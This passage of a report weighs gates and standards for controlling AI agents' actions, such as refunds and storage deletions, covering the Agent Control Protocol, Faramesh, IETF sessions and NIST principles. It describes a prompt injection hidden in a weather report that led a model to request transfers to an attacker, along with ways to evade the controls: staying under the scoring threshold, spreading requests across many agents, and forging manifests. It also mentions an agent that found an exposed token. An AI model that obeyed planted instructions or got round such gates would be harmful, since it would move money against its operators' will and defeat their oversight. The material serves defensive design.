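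The evidence that agents can't get around Faramesh is weaker. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, but the test tools were built to reject any call without a permit. Fatmi's design assumes that real tools will do the same, and they may not. Fatmi also reports 99.87% coverage during the bypass tests. By the paper's definition, about 13 attempts in 10,000 therefore ran without a valid permit, which is hard to reconcile with the report that no bypass succeeded. Faramesh's log records what the gate decided but not what happened next, so it can't show whether a refund went through.

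The Agent Control Protocol scores each request from 0 to 100, based on both the action and the agent's recent history. A payment starts at 35, a sensitive account adds 15 and a recent refusal adds 20. By default, the protocol approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person and refuses anything higher. Repeated requests raise the score, and three refusals within ten minutes temporarily block the agent. This could catch an agent that wrongly refunds 200 euros to 100 customers, even though each refund looks acceptable by itself.

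In Fernandez's main test, an agent made 500 transfer requests, each valid by itself. The same scoring without history approved all 500. With history, the protocol approved two, began sending requests to a person at about the third, and refused them after about 11. The test shows that using history changes the decisions, but not that those decisions are right. A legitimate refund agent also makes hundreds of similar requests, and with these settings the shop would have to handle almost all of them by hand.

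A smaller demonstration had the same problem. Instructions hidden in a weather report led a small language model to request two transfers of 9,999 to an attacker, and the protocol refused both. It then refused a legitimate transfer of 50 to a savings account, because the score depended on the type of action and account but not on the amount or payee. The third refusal locked the agent out for five minutes. Fernandez notes that a real system would class the savings account as less restricted and so refer the transfer to a person for review instead of refusing it.

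Fernandez also found ways to stay under the limits. An attacker who knows the formula can keep every request below the threshold for refusal, so the protocol includes a monitor that raises an alarm when refusals become unusually rare. The limits also apply to each agent separately, so if each agent gets two approvals before review, an attacker with 50 agents gets 100.

The decision takes less than a microsecond when the history is in memory, but looking up the history can take much longer. With ten parallel workers, the protocol handled 920,000 requests a second, but only 470 when Fernandez added a five-millisecond delay to each lookup.

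An approved agent receives a single-use token, which the target system uses later. With a suitable database, the protocol decides and issues the token in one step. But facts outside that database can still change before the target system acts, so the gap from Fernandez's proof remains for a refund at Stripe.

Schrock's manifest would let an agent learn what a service requires before any of these checks take place. In the example, releasing a payment requires approval from a named person on a verified device. The approval must be at most 15 minutes old and must match the amount, currency and payee in the service's own records. If the manifest is out of date, the agent may provide too little evidence, and the service will refuse the request. A forged manifest is more dangerous because an attacker could use it to trick an agent into sending them a signed approval, possibly with the manager's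 identity in it.

The manifest can also label an action as reversible, hard to reverse or irreversible. MCP's hints have no equivalent. However, the label is only advice, and it doesn't include a deadline for undoing the action or a command to undo it. If Railway marked its volume deletions as reversible, an agent would see the same label an hour after a deletion and three days after it.

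## Choose between a shared internet standard and controls in each application

The shop can run a gate like Das's entirely inside its own systems. A shared standard matters once other companies have to understand the gate's permissions, for example if Stripe needs to check for itself that a manager approved a refund. Das argues that the internet lacks a common layer for this. The main objection is that such a layer would have too little information about each action to evaluate it.

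### What a shared layer would add

Without a common format, each agent program needs a separate arrangement with each service, so 20 programs and 30 services could need 600 arrangements. With a common format, each program and service would implement it once, for a total of 50 implementations. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record an engineer, Suhas Nandakumar, saying at a July meeting that dozens of agent frameworks each have their own way of carrying messages, and that keys left within reach of any program create security gaps. The token that the PocketOS agent found had been left within reach in this way.

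Shared standards are most needed between organisations. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal opinion piece, argues that there is little reason to standardise how people talk to their own agents, but that communication between agents, or between agents and tools, will need standards because the two sides often belong to different organisations.

In an example from the July meeting, a traveller whose agent has arranged a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". If the agent handed the bookings to other companies' agents, the instruction has to pass through all of those agents to reach the right booking. HTTP treats each request separately, so the companies need some shared way to refer to the original task.

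Das's other main argument is that applications can be compromised. If the shop's refund program contains both the rule about large refunds and the key to Stripe, an attacker who takes over the program can skip the rule and use the key. This is a good reason to move the check and the key into a separate program, but the shop can do that today without agreeing on a format with anyone. The only reason for an internet standard is the need to work across companies.

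### What only the application knows

A common format can carry the words "returned item 2093", but a general-purpose gate can't check whether the item is in the warehouse, which determines whether the shop owes the refund.

More fields would help, but every industry needs different ones. Das wants one structure to cover refunds, valve movements, satellite commands and medical devices. At the July meeting, Artur Hecker warned that work on a common protocol would never finish unless the protocol left out the details of each use. He thought it should include at most some general information and pointers to data that the protocol doesn't interpret. He was discussing the context that agents pass to one another, but a common format for actions has the same problem.

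Gates aren't new either. Since the 1970s, designers of secure operating systems have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks every access and that no program can bypass or alter. Das accepts that payment systems, network devices and operating systems already authorise individual actions, and suggests installing the new gate as a plug-in for an API gateway, a product that many companies already use to filter requests. Das claims only that no general layer across all these fields requires approval of the specific action before releasing it. That may be true, but Das argues from the structure of such systems rather than from evidence that separate gates fail more often than a shared one would.

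### What the end-to-end argument supports

Network designers have argued for decades about where to put such functions. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, the classic 1984 paper by Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, uses as its main example a file sent from one computer to another. The network can check every packet on the way, but the file can also be damaged on a disk, in memory or by a faulty program. To catch all these errors, the receiving computer has to check the stored file against the original.

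"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on each link between machines. One machine occasionally swapped bytes while the data was in its memory, where those checks didn't apply. Programmers had trusted the network and ended up correcting damaged files by hand from old printouts.

The paper concludes that if a function depends on knowledge that only the application has, only the application can perform it completely. A partial version in the network can still be useful, mainly for improving performance.

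The shop knows whether the customer is owed a refund, and Stripe controls whether the money moves. Equipment between them has no information about either. The end-to-end argument therefore counts against a shared layer that decides whether a refund is right. The shop should keep that decision, and the last check should be at Stripe or in the program that sends requests to it.

However, the end-to-end argument concerns where a function runs, and two ends can still use a common format. TLS is a shared standard, but the encryption happens at the two ends of the connection. Similarly, companies could agree on how to write an action digest, an expiry time, a single-use number and an outcome, while each service defines what its own actions mean. The end-to-end argument supports this version of a common layer best. Das's design can fit it, since the owner sets the rules and the gate is next to the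 effect. A gate in a general-purpose proxy fits less well, because it may not be able to interpret the request it is checking.

The Personal Agent Protocol takes roughly this approach for customers' own agents. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing it with partners that include Stripe, Shopify and Walmart (The Paypers, *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*). The company that would carry out a consequential action describes it in a numbered revision, and the customer approves that exact revision (Charles, 2026, *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*). If the shop changed a proposed refund from 480 euros to 430, the customer would have to approve the new revision. Because the company describes the action, the protocol doesn't need to define refunds. The specification was only at version 0.1 in October, and it doesn't cover requests that the shop's own agent sends to Stripe.

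### Where the proposals stand

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF doesn't endorse a draft by publishing it. Das submitted the main draft as an individual and marked it "Informational", so it would not become an IETF standard even if it were published in the IETF's permanent series of documents. Das asks the IETF whether the gap is real, whether other work already covers it and which group should take it up. The draft cites 23 other drafts, but Das wrote those too, so they are not evidence of support from anyone else.

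Das also says the design is patent-pending and cites an international patent application. If a patent is granted, a company that builds on the design could need a licence, so it should take legal advice first.

The IETF has been considering broader standards for agents. Before forming a working group, it often holds an open session to find out whether enough people agree on the problem. It held two such sessions on agents in Vienna in July 2026. At one of them, agentproto, the chairs took a non-binding show of hands on 23 July.

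| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

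Most attendees wanted a group but disagreed with its proposed scope, and far more people offered to write or review documents than to build anything. Mark Nottingham asked why it was better to build these functions into a protocol than to manage them at the endpoints. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, would rebuild their work on a new one. Stephen Farrell pointed out that nobody had shown that agents could safely pass on such complicated authorisation information, and suggested waiting until somebody had.

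These objections concerned a protocol for managing agents' sessions and context. Execution control was never agentproto's subject, and the group's IETF slides left authorisation to the OAuth group and identity to another group, WIMSE. Chartering agentproto would therefore not produce the layer that Das wants. The group's IETF page, *Agent Communication Protocols*, listed it as not yet chartered shortly before the session. By October another group's charter named agentproto as a group to coordinate with, but that doesn't establish that agentproto has a charter.

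That other group is DAWN, short for Discovery of Agents With Names. Its July session was also divided over scope. Some people wanted agents to be able to find any service on the internet, while Jonathan Rosenberg called that unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single organisation or domain. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, the responsible director, Éric Vyncke, ended the session unsure whether a group would be formed. On 31 August, a member of the IETF's steering group blocked the draft charter in a ballot, also over scope.

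The IETF has since approved the charter, and its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), last updated on 22 October, lists DAWN as an active working group. The group will standardise how a program finds an agent and learns how to reach it. The charter excludes managing agents' identities, evaluating how far to trust them and all communication after the initial discovery. At the July session, Steven Mih asked for a verifiable record of agents' actions, but the group's planned documents don't include one. DAWN may help the shop's agent find a courier's agent, but it won't help either company decide whether to let a booking go through. The proposed auditing group would come closer to helping with that decision, though it would only record actions, not control them.

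### What NIST is building on

The US standards institute, NIST, is trying to apply existing identity standards to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a project to demonstrate this and received more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles based partly on those responses.

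Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are high. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. Several of these protections have to work together. For example, if an attacker tricks a refund agent into misusing its authority, narrow permissions limit the damage, but a separate policy check is still needed to refuse the refund.

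A separate gate fits these principles well, but the principles don't require a new internet layer, and none of the protections in the summary concerns undoing an action. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans laboratory demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example designs.

According to Biometric Update, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference in October that more respondents favoured extending existing standards than making more radical changes. He gave no figures. NIST had asked how to apply existing identity standards, which probably attracted people who already favoured them, so the responses are weak evidence of what engineers in general prefer.

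NIST leans the same way, arguing in an August post that building on existing standards will leave developers better prepared for future problems. According to a summary by the Japanese technology site @IT, the standards NIST recommends for finer control include two OAuth extensions, one for describing a single action in detail and one for carrying authorisation through a chain of services. They also include AuthZEN, which gives applications a common way to check with a separate program whether to allow something. AuthZEN is close to the compromise that the end-to-end argument suggests, because the request has a standard form but each company writes its own rules for deciding it.

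For now, the shop should build its own gate and use these standards wherever its providers support them. It should keep its action records in a simple, documented format so it can convert them if a common format appears.

### Which actions to control first

Das recommends introducing a gate in three modes, so that its owner can find faults before it blocks anything.

- In observe mode, the gate checks each action and logs the result but never blocks anything.
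- In permissive mode, it refuses an action with an invalid or expired permission, but flags and allows one with no permission at all.
- In strict mode, it refuses every action without a valid permission.

Permissive mode catches mistakes, such as an amount that changed after approval, but an attacker can bypass it by leaving out the permission. The shop should use it only as a short stage with an end date.

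Das advises starting with the most damaging actions, such as bulk data exports and large payments. A sensible order for the shop would be:

| Order | Action | How to introduce the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleting a storage volume | Test on throwaway volumes, then go straight to strict |
| 2 | Refunds above 277 euros | Two weeks in observe, a short permissive stage, then strict |
| 3 | Smaller refunds | The same stages, after the larger refunds reach strict; a daily cap applies throughout |
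| 4 | Emails | Observe first, then strict for messages with personal data or promises of money |

Deletions should skip observe mode because the gate would then log the loss of the live database without preventing it. The shop also deletes only ten volumes a month, so two weeks of observation would cover about five, too few to learn much from. If the gate wrongly refuses a deletion, the shop only uses a little extra storage until somebody fixes the problem, so the gate can be strict from the start.

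Refunds are different because the shop makes many of them, and each wrongful refusal affects a customer. Observing refunds first is worth the risk as long as the shop keeps its existing approvals.

### When to change modes

Das recommends logging in observe mode to measure coverage but sets no thresholds for leaving that mode. The shop needs four measures, and the limits below are illustrative.

| Measure | How to calculate it | To leave observe mode | To enter strict mode |
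|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of refunds in Stripe's records that also appear in the gate's log | 99% | 100% |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of correct refunds that the gate refuses, or would refuse | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
| Added delay | The gate's own time for the slowest 1% of refunds, without the wait for an approver | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| Unreconciled outcomes | Refunds whose outcome is still unknown after 24 hours | No more than before the gate | None without a named person working on it |

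The shop has to measure coverage against Stripe's records because the gate can't log a refund that never reached it. Suppose Stripe recorded 14,000 refunds over two weeks and the gate logged 13,720 of them, which is 98% coverage. If the other 280 all came from a help-desk program with its own Stripe key, strict mode would not stop any of them. The shop would have to withdraw that key and send the program's refunds through the gate.

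In observe mode, staff find wrongful refusals by reviewing the refunds the gate would have blocked. Suppose it would have blocked 150 of the 13,720, and 137 of those were correct refunds that failed because one program wrote "480" and another "480.00". Strict mode would have turned away about ten customers a day. After fixing the format, the shop should measure again. If the gate then handles 3,000 correct refunds without a wrongful refusal, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, or less than about one refund a day at this volume.

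A low refusal rate could also mean that the gate lets everything through. Before each change of mode, the shop should send some altered requests in Stripe's test environment and confirm that the gate detects all of them.

The shop should judge the delay by the slowest cases, because a few refunds can wait so long that their approval expires even when the average delay is short.

Observe mode reveals little about unreconciled outcomes, because a crash can't use up a permission while the gate is only monitoring. The shop should therefore apply strict mode to one refund in 20 at first, and extend it only if the rate of unknown outcomes is similar to the rate for the other 19.

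Each type of action should have its own mode, so that a problem with refunds never loosens the control on deletions. The shop should also decide in advance when to return an action to permissive mode. For example, if the gate wrongly refuses more than 1% of small refunds for an hour, two named people could return those refunds to permissive mode until the next morning and record who decided and why. Deletions should stay in strict mode even then, because they can wait until the gate is working again.
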